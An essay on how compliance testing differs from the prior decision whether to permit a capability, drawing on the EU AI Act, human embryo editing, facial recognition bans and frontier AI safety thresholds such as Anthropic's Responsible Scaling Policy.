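# Compliance testing and the prior decision whether a capability should exist

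## What compliance testing answers and what it takes for granted

Compliance testing checks a system against requirements that someone set beforehand. Inspectors test lifts against a load limit, and carmakers crash-test new cars against injury limits. Regulators and companies now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). In the European Union, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants will soon have to show that the software meets legal requirements. Developers of the most capable AI models test new ones for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and compare the results with thresholds they announced in advance.

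Every compliance test depends on an earlier permission decision about whether anyone may build, sell or use a capability or practice at all, as distinct from the conditions they must meet. Before anyone can check a lift against its load limit, for example, someone has to accept that buildings may have lifts. Nobody disputes that, but much of the argument about software that reads a worker's mood from her voice, or a model that could help design a pathogen, is about whether to permit it at all.

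Three questions are easy to run together here:

1. May this kind of thing exist?
2. If so, under what conditions?
3. Does this particular one meet them?

Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, different people answer the three questions. The European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, answered the first when they settled the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. They answered most of the second by setting the requirements that high-risk systems must meet to be allowed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add uses to the high-risk list if they are at least as risky as those already on it, and it must weigh the system's likely benefits as well as the harm. The provider, the company that develops a system and places it on the market, answers the third question, or an outside body does so by examining the provider's work.

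Testing settles only the third. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archive copy of the 2024 text, defines conformity assessment (the legal form of compliance testing in EU product law) in Article 3 as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in one particular section of the law. A pass therefore means that companies may sell this system if they may sell systems of its kind on these terms.

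Test results can still bear on whether a capability should exist. If every system of some kind is very inaccurate, lawmakers have a reason to ban that kind. A requirement so strict that no system could meet it would also be a ban in effect. In both cases, though, someone has to decide what level of performance is acceptable, and the reasons for that decision don't come from the measurements.

### Building, selling and using

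The word "exist" is also ambiguous. It can mean that someone has built a system, that someone has placed it on the market, or that someone uses it. A ban can cover any one of these without covering the others.

The AI Act barely regulates the building of AI systems. It exempts research, testing and development done before the provider places a system on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free. Putting a system into service covers supplying it for first use, including when a company supplies it to itself.

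The prohibitions differ in scope. The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education applies to placing systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. The ban on "real-time" remote biometric identification, which means picking people out of a crowd by their faces or other bodily features as they pass, applies only to use by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, so a company may sell the equipment. The police may still use it for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, but a court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, after considering whether it is necessary and proportionate. Each approval is itself a small decision about whether to permit the technology's use, and a good accuracy score would not be enough to obtain it.

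The same limit appears in the newest bans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added prohibitions on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The prohibitions target supply and use. Lawmakers noted in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images.

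This matters for testing because a system can be tested before it is sold but not before it is built, except by inference from earlier or smaller systems. Waiting until a mood-reading program is built to test it adds little risk, since the harm comes from its use. The risk may be greater with a model that is dangerous even when it is only stored on a company's servers, because a thief could copy it or it could do damage from inside. Anyone who wants to prevent such a model from being built has to decide without its own test results.

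### How a high-risk system passes

Conformity assessment under the AI Act starts from a system's purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, employment, education and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the intended purpose, as the provider defines it, determines whether a system falls under one of these uses. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. A separate route covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

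Once a system counts as high-risk, it must meet legal requirements that *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) groups into seven categories: risk management; data governance; technical documentation; record-keeping; information for deployers (those who use the system under their own authority); human oversight; and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are broad. For instance, the law requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify what level is appropriate for a program that ranks job applicants.

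Harmonised standards are meant to fill the gap. A harmonised standard is a technical standard written at the Commission's request, in this case by CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its system meets the matching legal requirement. A provider may comply in some other way, but it must then demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

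So far there are almost no standards to follow. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, reports that by October 2026 they had produced one harmonised standard and were still developing the rest. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that standard, EN 18286, as taking effect on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering quality management systems, so it concerns how a company organises its work and sets no threshold that a given system's behaviour must meet.

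Whoever drafts the missing standards will answer part of the second question, because they must turn "appropriate" into something an assessor can check. That gives some weight to a complaint about how openly the standards are drafted. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission on this in November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

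The assessment takes one of two main forms. Under Annex VI, internal control, the provider examines itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the text, the provider must verify its quality management system, examine its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verify its design and development process. Under Annex VII, an outside organisation called a notified body examines the provider. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the body to assess the quality management system and the technical documentation, and to keep the quality system under surveillance afterwards.

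Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, Annex III systems in seven of the eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, go through internal control, so most providers will never deal with a notified body. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, called common specifications. If neither is available, it must go to a notified body. If the duties applied today, with only the quality management standard in place, a provider of biometric software would probably have to do so.

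After the assessment, the provider affixes the CE marking to indicate that the system conforms to the requirements. The marking is the provider's own statement, even when an outside body examined the system. A later substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason given in its recitals is that the standards were late. The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the two that the Omnibus added have applied since 2 December 2026. The EU could enforce its original bans almost three years before its tests for Annex III systems because a ban does not require a standard for what counts as passing.

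The risk assessment required by Article 9 of the Act does not reopen the permission decision. Providers must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figure, so under internal control the provider makes that judgement about its own product. But the article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Someone might object that employers should not use software to read their staff's feelings, however well it works. No design change can answer that objection, so Article 9 does not require the provider to consider it.

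### Capability evaluations and thresholds

The same three questions apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, though the procedure is looser. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often whether it could help cause serious harm. It becomes compliance testing only when someone compares the result with a requirement. A capability threshold provides such a requirement. It is a level of ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will add protections or stop.

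Suppose an evaluator gives a model a hundred problems that come up when growing a dangerous virus, and the model solves sixty-two. That score is a finding about the model. If the developer had promised extra safeguards at fifty, the model has also crossed a threshold, which is a compliance result. The developer chose fifty as the threshold, and safeguards over abandoning the model, before the test began, so the score doesn't explain either choice. A threshold that leads to safeguards concerns how to manage a capability, whereas one that leads to stopping is an attempt to decide in advance whether the capability should exist, with the test determining only when that decision takes effect.

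A risk threshold, by contrast, is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that will be accepted. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of those two quantities. Someone converting sixty-two solved problems into a probability of harm would have to estimate three things that an evaluation of the model alone does not measure: how many people would try to cause harm, how many of them would fail without the model, and how often the safeguards would hold.

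EU law also uses capability to sort models into classes. The AGORA copy of the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold is based on comparison with other models, not on a level of danger, so it rises as the field advances. Meeting it does not make a model unlawful, but it does bring duties. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find.

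These models have no harmonised standards either. The European Parliament's researchers found that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission instead points providers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. Under that code, each provider must define four responsibilities and choose who holds them: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). It must also describe the allocation in its own safety framework.

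### The same software on both sides of a phone call

A test score can't settle whether an emotion recognition system is legal, because the Act's rules depend on where and why it is used. The Act defines such a system as one for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which includes the face and voice. Article 5 prohibits inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law, lists it with remote identification among the biometric systems in Annex III.

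Suppose a call centre buys a program to monitor customers. The program listens to telephone calls and flags anger, and it is right nine times out of ten. Voice recognition that tracks customers' emotions falls outside the ban, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary of official guidance by the law firm CMS. The program is high-risk, so from December 2027 a provider bringing it to market will need a conformity assessment, probably by a notified body, and a CE marking.

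Now suppose the manager switches the program to the employee's voice. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a nearly identical case in *Prohibited practices*, where it says that call centres break the law when they use webcams and voice recognition to track their employees' emotions, such as anger. The program's code and accuracy have not changed. Even if an update made the program right every time, the manager would still be breaking the law, because the ban in Article 5 has no exception for accurate systems.

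The provider may have done nothing wrong, because the ban on supply covers only systems supplied for the forbidden purpose, and this provider sold its program for listening to customers. The manager, as deployer, has broken the separate ban on use. A system that an employer installs for medical or safety reasons is exempt from the prohibition and is classified as high-risk instead. A system that detects fatigue in pilots is also outside the ban, but because the official guidance treats fatigue as a physical state and not as an emotion.

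The CE marking on the customer version would not mean that the call centre may use it, either. *Recital 63* of the Act warns against reading high-risk classification as a sign "that the use of the system is lawful" under other EU or national law. The lawmakers had this sort of product in mind, since the recital mentions polygraphs and other systems that detect people's emotional state. A call centre might pass every check in the Act and still have no lawful ground, under data protection law, for analysing its customers' voices. The Commission's draft guidelines also state that high-risk classification does not amount to a prohibition.

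The ban does not cover the customer version, and the assessment requirement does not take effect for another year. Under the transitional rules in the Omnibus, a private company that puts such a program on the market before December 2027 can keep selling it without an assessment as long as its design does not change. Data protection law applies to the customer version in the meantime.

### Four views of the permission decision

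In the call centre, lawmakers allowed one use and forbade the other, and no accuracy score distinguishes the two. There are four competing views on whether tests could ever make that distinction. The first is that people must decide whether to permit a capability before testing it, because a test can only apply requirements that already assume the capability may exist. The second is that a danger threshold set in advance can turn a test result into a decision to go ahead or stop. The third is that people should judge particular uses rather than the capability, and permit or forbid each use according to its purpose and the safeguards around it. The fourth is that judgement and testing have to proceed together, with people revising what they permit as the results come in.

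## The case for deciding before testing

The fullest defences of the first view come from the debate over editing human embryos. Gene-editing tools have made it possible to alter a child's DNA before pregnancy begins, and scientists have had to ask whether anyone should do so as well as how to do it safely. David Baltimore, the biologist who chaired an international summit on the subject in 2015, opened it by asking, "How, if at all, do we as a society want to use this capability?" The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who helped to organise the summit, quotes him in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (Baylis, 2017). People who want the permission decision made first are trying to ensure that society can still choose not to use a capability.

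They complain that those words drop out once experts start writing standards. An opinion article in The Hill called it "entirely backward" for a small group to settle how to edit embryos while the question of whether to do it at all was set aside. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told the magazine Undark that would-be customers cannot settle the matter either, because "it's a societal question" (Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026). The strongest version of this view is that writing a pass mark means accepting that something may pass. If no one with the authority to accept that has done so, the people drafting the standard have given permission themselves, perhaps without noticing.

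A society that decides before testing can still decide to go ahead. Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu (2016), in *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing*, argue that the moral case for pursuing embryo editing to prevent disease is stronger than the case against it. Someone could accept their conclusion and still insist that society reach it before a clinic starts work.

### One argument from logic and two from experience

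The logical argument goes back to David Hume, who observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Factual findings alone cannot entail that a thing ought to exist. Suppose trials showed that embryo editing was perfectly accurate and that every resulting child was healthy. The conclusion that clinics may offer it would still require a further premise, such as that parents may change their descendants' genes if nobody's health suffers. Someone who thinks parents should not choose their children's genes can reject that premise without disputing the trial results.

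Some philosophers deny that the gap between "is" and "ought" is absolute. John Searle argued in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) that if someone has in fact promised to pay five dollars, it follows that they ought to pay. But his example relies on the practice of promising, which already has rules about what promises require. When a technology is new and people disagree about whether to accept it, no settled practice supplies the missing premise.

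The logical argument is sound, but it proves less than its users sometimes want. Test findings alone can't establish that a capability should exist, but they can't establish that it shouldn't either. Both conclusions require a value judgement that the tests don't supply, but logic doesn't require making that judgement before testing. A parliament could order every test it liked, read the results, and only then debate what to permit, without committing a fallacy. The two empirical arguments are needed to show that the judgement should come first.

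One reason to decide before testing is that when an authority publishes a test, people assume that passing it will earn them permission. Someone who passed a driving test would be astonished to learn that the state had not yet decided whether to allow driving. Sometimes this link is written into law. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency objects, and the grounds for objecting mostly concern danger to the volunteers and the quality of the study. An official who thought the drug should not exist could not object for that reason. An authority can announce that passing a test is necessary but not sufficient for permission, though people may forget the announcement.

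The other empirical argument is that refusing a technology becomes harder during the years it takes to test it. Investors put money into it and researchers build careers on it, even if the reasons for refusing have not changed. This is half of what philosophers of technology call the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The other half is that people who decide early know little about the technology, which is the main objection to deciding before testing.

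Psychologists have measured part of this effect. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine running a company that had spent most of its research budget on a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a better one. About 85 per cent would have spent the remaining money to finish the plane. When the company had spent nothing on it, only 17 per cent would have paid to build it. The experiment shows that spending makes people reluctant to stop their own projects. But a regulator has not spent the money, so the argument works only if the investors' reluctance reaches the regulator through lobbying, jobs or public expectation. Case histories are needed to establish whether it does.

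### Heritable genome editing

Most gene editing changes cells that a patient does not pass on to children. In 2023, the FDA approved the first treatment based on Crispr, the best-known editing tool, which treats sickle cell disease. Heritable (or germline) editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm, so the change reaches every cell of the resulting child and may pass to that child's descendants.

The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the closing statement of that year's summit, treats heritable and non-heritable editing differently. It says existing regulators can weigh the risks and benefits of non-heritable editing, as they do for other therapies. It says any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible until researchers have resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy and there is "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".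 It concludes that no proposed use has met these conditions and recommends revisiting the matter regularly.

They accepted that laboratory research on embryos could proceed before there was consensus, provided that nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. But laboratory work can't fully establish that editing is safe. Crispr often edits some of an embryo's cells and not others, a problem called mosaicism, and technicians can safely remove only a few cells to check. According to Undark, the US and British academies found it "difficult to envision", in a 2020 report, a method that could establish before implantation that every cell was correct. The International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) wants evidence of safety across several generations, which would require following edited people and their descendants. So anyone who decides before edited children exist must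 do so without the most important results.

The second condition was soon changed. Fourteen months after the summit, a committee from two of the host academies published *Human Genome Editing: Science, Ethics, and Governance* (2017). It concluded that clinical trials of heritable editing "should be permitted" for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. Its first criterion was the absence of reasonable alternatives. Baylis, who had signed the 2015 statement, called this an about-face. In her reading, the committee had replaced the question of whether to edit the germline with the question of which purposes to edit it for. The public could still discuss enhancement (changes that make healthy people taller or cleverer), but the committee had already accepted editing for therapy.

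Baylis suspected that the committee expected scientists to meet the safety condition eventually but thought consensus was hopeless. She pointed out that even the safety condition requires a debate about how safe is safe enough. Her argument that the question of whether to alter human heredity comes before the question of how is therefore partly about who gets a say. Lay people have as much standing as geneticists on the first question, but much less once the discussion has moved to error rates.

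In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. *Why we need a 3-year moratorium on gene-edited babies* (2018), an opinion article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project, reports that he gave the 2017 report as one reason he had felt free to proceed. The article doubts his interpretation but says the experts "left the door too open". This is about as direct as evidence for the argument from expectations gets, because the scientist read a list of criteria as permission. But it is a single case, and his explanation is self-serving. His project fails the first criterion on the list, since there are other ways to avoid HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for illegal medical practice.

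The reaction of scientific leaders is better evidence, because they did assume that passing a test would bring permission. In a *Science* editorial, the presidents of three national academies called for criteria and standards for editing embryos for reproduction. An essay from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, pointed out that the presidents expected editing that met the standards to be "deemed permissible", and that they asked for "broad scientific consensus" where the 2015 statement had asked for broad societal consensus.

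The academies then set up an international commission to identify scientific, medical and ethical requirements for clinical use. The National Academies' *International Commission on Clinical Use of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2019) describes this task as applying only "if society concludes" that such uses are acceptable. The commission's 2020 report concentrated on the technical side and set out a path by which a first clinical use might proceed. It left each country to decide whether to permit such use, and recommended extensive societal dialogue before any country decided. Dialogue is much weaker than consensus, because a government can hold a dialogue and then disregard the views expressed in it.

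Critics disagreed about the report's separation of technical and ethical questions. Scully (2020), in *Heritable human genome editing*, accepted that the line was artificial but still saw the report's restraint as a step in the right direction. Dickenson, Hasson and Darnovsky (2020), in *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable*, objected that scientists and bioethicists were now mostly drawing up a roadmap when the earlier consensus against heritable changes might well have been correct. Their worry is reasonable, because even if a commission leaves open whether to proceed, a detailed route to the clinic is more useful to people who want to proceed than to people who don't. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers again said that neither the safety evidence nor the societal debate was complete.

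A serious problem with the 2015 condition is that nobody knows how to tell when it has been met. The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'* argues that people disagree too deeply to reach consensus, beginning with the status of the embryo. Baylis conceded that she had no complete answer. She pointed to groups that decide without unanimity, such as Quakers, who look for a shared sense of direction, and Navajo communities, who talk until opponents no longer think it worthwhile to press their case. It is hard to see how several billion people would use either method.

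Surveys don't show a consensus either. Undark describes a 2020 Pew Research Center poll in which majorities in all 20 countries surveyed favoured gene editing to treat a serious condition a baby would have at birth, while majorities in 16 of them considered research on gene editing a misuse of technology. If consensus is unattainable, requiring it amounts to a ban, and Baylis (2019), who still defended consensus as the ethical threshold, would need to defend the requirement as a ban.

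#### Bans, start-ups and a moratorium

Lawmakers had meanwhile been deciding without waiting for consensus. In 1997 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on biomedicine. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites its Article 13, which allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. Crispr editing was more than a decade away, so there was nothing to test. According to the article in The Hill, some 70 countries prohibit heritable editing. Radiation protection law also requires a decision on a new practice before it is used, under a rule called justification.

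The American ban works by preventing the test. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words, the Aderholt Amendment, to its annual spending bills to stop the FDA from considering any trial that involves an edited embryo. The House of Representatives passed the latest version in June 2026. As Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, the rider forbids the agency to spend money even on receiving such an application, and no such application may take effect. The bar on receiving applications matters because the clock in the 30-day rule cannot start until the FDA receives one.

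Members of Congress have argued over this feature. In 2019 a subcommittee chairman, Sanford Bishop, took the rider out of the bill, then agreed to restore it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for policy took up the subject. Nita Lowey also accepted the rider, but complained of "a blanket denial" that ignored the merits of each case (Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*, 2019). Her description is accurate, but people who favour deciding first would not take it as a criticism, because a regulator that considers each case on its merits has already accepted that some case might succeed. The rider's weakness is that Congress has never held the fuller debate Bishop was waiting for.

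That debate became more urgent in 2025, when reporters found three start-ups that wanted to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics, which had been lobbying to revise the rider, closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another firm, Origin Genomics. Preventive's backers include the family office of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to a reporter interviewed by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, calls embryo editing potentially one of the century's most important health technologies "if proven to be safe" (Piquard, 2026, in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*). Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics aims to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Both firms present the matter as one that evidence can settle,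 and neither includes the 2015 condition about society's agreement.

Three professional bodies, including ISCT, responded in May 2025 by calling for a ten-year international moratorium, which Foong (2025) describes in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*. ISCT repeated the call that November and asked regulators, funders and journal editors to deny legitimacy to anyone who pursued heritable editing outside established legal and ethical frameworks. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) restated the case in August 2026, citing lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical and governance questions. Laboratory results could eventually remove the safety objection, but Smith and Hunt also want the moratorium to last until society reaches a consensus, which restores the abandoned consensus requirement of the 2015 statement.

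People who agree that few patients need embryo editing can still disagree about what it is for. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already screen embryos and implant a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would pass the disease to every embryo. Smith and Hunt treat the lack of need as a reason to wait. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, also noted how few cases there are at a conference in Berkeley in 2025, but he concluded that germline modification "is only for enhancement" and that most people in the room would want it for smarter babies.

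Scientists also disagree about their own role in the decision. After Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported progress in editing embryos more precisely, Egli said that scientists provide the data and then "let others take over". Knoepfler (2026) replied in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* that scientists need to be deeply involved in the discussion. Knoepfler supports the laboratory work but, at least for now, opposes using it to make children.

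The record so far gives mixed support to the argument about money. Investors have backed start-ups, one firm has lobbied against the rider, and others have considered working in Honduras or the United Arab Emirates. Yet the ban survived a decade of rapid technical progress, and the House renewed it after the start-ups had raised their money. The sums are still small compared with those in AI, and the main test will come if a firm can show Congress good safety data and waiting patients.

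### Facial recognition

Testing of facial recognition began many years before decisions about whether to allow it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests whether a program given a photograph of a person can find another picture of that person in a gallery of millions. NIST reported that the best software failed in 5 per cent of searches in 2010, 4 per cent in 2014 and 0.2 per cent in 2018. Using NIST's results, William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the figure for the leading program at 0.08 per cent by April 2020. The galleries changed between rounds, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but accuracy clearly improved. Over the same period, American cities began to ban their own police and agencies from using the technology.

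| Year | Searches failed by the best software | US cities banning government use |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5% | None |
| 2014 | 4% | None |
| 2018 | 0.2% | None |
| 2019–2020 | 0.08% | San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley, Boston, Portland (Oregon) and others |

If accuracy had been the main objection, we would expect the bans to have come in 2010, when the software was poor. They came later partly because few police forces could do much with poor software, so there was little reason to ban it. Another reason is that accuracy differed between racial groups. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 programs and found that, when checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested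 Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shop's security video.

But San Francisco's lawmakers also raised an objection that improving the software could not resolve. They warned in their ordinance of May 2019 that the technology would threaten people's ability "to live free of continuous government monitoring". Accurate software makes such monitoring easier. An official could reconstruct a stranger's movements for a month with a camera network that is almost never wrong, but would struggle to follow anyone with one that misidentifies one passer-by in ten. Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger argued for a complete ban in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), partly because they expected limited uses to accustom people to the technology and so lead to wider ones. Nabil Hassein,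 a software developer, objected in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) to efforts to make the software better at recognising Black faces, arguing that the police would use the improvement against Black people.

Test results still matter under this argument, but a better result becomes a reason for concern. Someone worried about wrongful arrests sees a lower error rate as good news, while someone worried about surveillance sees it as a warning, and both can be right about the harm they have in mind. A more accurate program would probably have spared Williams, but it would also have made it easier to track everyone else who walked past the camera. NIST's tests cannot determine how to weigh those effects against each other, or against the crimes that police might solve.

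The reason for a ban matters, because a ban based on a technology's inaccuracy is open to reconsideration when accuracy improves. When Boston was considering its ban on facial recognition in 2020, the police commissioner, William Gross, said that he had no interest in the technology until it was completely accurate. Virginia shows where this reasoning can lead. In 2021 its legislature barred local police from using facial recognition without specific authorisation by law. A year later it replaced the bar with a statute permitting a list of uses, provided that the software had scored at least 98 per cent true matches in a relevant NIST test and that its performance varied little between demographic groups. Virginia thus made trials that NIST had designed to measure software part of the conditions for police use. The legislators still had to choose the 98 per cent threshold and the permitted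 uses.

The evidence is again uneven, but prior spending seems to make refusal harder without making it impossible. San Francisco's police were not using facial recognition when the city banned it, so the ban disrupted little of their work. Detroit's police bought a system in 2017, and the city council renewed the contract in 2020, months after the arrest of Williams. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022 during a rise in violent crime, a change that had more to do with fear than with sunk costs. Companies have also abandoned large investments. In 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and in 2021 Facebook announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

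### Declining to build

Computer scientists have written about whether a capability should exist, though much less than about how to make systems better. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, Baumer and Silberman (2011) noticed that researchers who study how people use computers nearly always finish by recommending something to build. They proposed three questions that might lead to a different recommendation. Could a low-tech or non-technological approach work equally well? Would the technology cause more trouble than the situation it is meant to address? Does it solve the real problem, or only a version that a computer can handle?

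A designer can ask all of these questions before writing any code, which makes them more practical than a demand for societal consensus. But the second question requires forecasting harm, and a designer who wants to build the system is not the most reliable person to do that. Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) raised the subject at the main academic conference on fairness in computing, in a session called *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*. The field had mostly worked on making systems fairer and more transparent. That work helps only if the system should exist, and if it should not, making it fairer may make it harder to get rid of.

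In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask first whether AI systems work. They argue that many deployed systems don't, and that critics who go straight to the ethics of a product have accepted the seller's claims about what it can do. They sort the failures into impossible tasks, faulty engineering, breakdowns after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about performance. A program sold as able to read criminality from a face belongs in the first group. Debating whether society should accept such a program gives it undeserved credibility.

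There is a good practical case for testing first. People who disagree about surveillance or privacy can still agree that a broken product should come off the market, and consumer protection law already provides ways to remove it. Checking that a system works is also often easier than settling a moral dispute. The risk, as seen in Boston and Virginia, is that opponents who rely on a product's failures may have few arguments left once engineers fix those failures.

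Raji and colleagues' position is closer to the first view than it looks, because they don't claim that a system should be allowed just because it works. They use testing to reject systems early, which is enough as long as everyone agrees that there is no reason to allow a useless system. If a system passes, someone still has to decide whether to allow it. Testing first also depends on being able to find out easily and safely whether something works. Researchers can test a face-matching program on stored photographs, but a full trial of embryo editing requires the birth of a child.

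## The case for letting thresholds decide

People who want tests to settle the matter can grant that measurements contain no value judgement. They propose making the judgement early and writing it into the test. Suppose a government bans the release of any model able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and evaluators later find that a new model can do it. The ban then covers that model, and no one has to reopen the moral argument. On this view, a test result decides whether a capability should exist, provided that someone with authority has fixed in advance which result would rule it out.

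Medical researchers already do roughly this. Before a large drug trial begins, the organisers usually agree on a stopping rule, which specifies how big a gap in deaths or illness between two groups of patients would end the trial early. They set it in advance because they know they will be tempted to continue once the sponsor has spent a lot of money and the researchers want a finished study. An independent committee then monitors the results. Committees tend to treat the rule as strong guidance rather than an automatic switch, but a sponsor who ignored a clear breach would need a strong justification.

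The same reasoning answers the worry about sunk costs, because people can write down the conditions for refusing a technology before investors put money into it. This works only if people can tell when those conditions have been met and the developer cannot quietly drop the promised response.

### From a threat to a release decision

AI developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Most of these frameworks followed an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes the commitment 16 companies made there to define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks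 below those thresholds. That promise summarizes the second view, except that each company chooses its own thresholds.

One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This version took effect in July 2026. One of its threat scenarios concerns existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

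Anthropic's staff run capability evaluations and gather other evidence to find out whether a model has reached that point, but the policy does not list tests or set a pass mark. The company writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so its staff have to argue from the evidence as a whole. In May 2025, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold but could no longer rule it out.

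The safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic also vets customers who want exemptions from the classifiers, pays outsiders who find ways around its protections, and guards the model against theft.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Staff draft it and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. If a major part of the case for going ahead is that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

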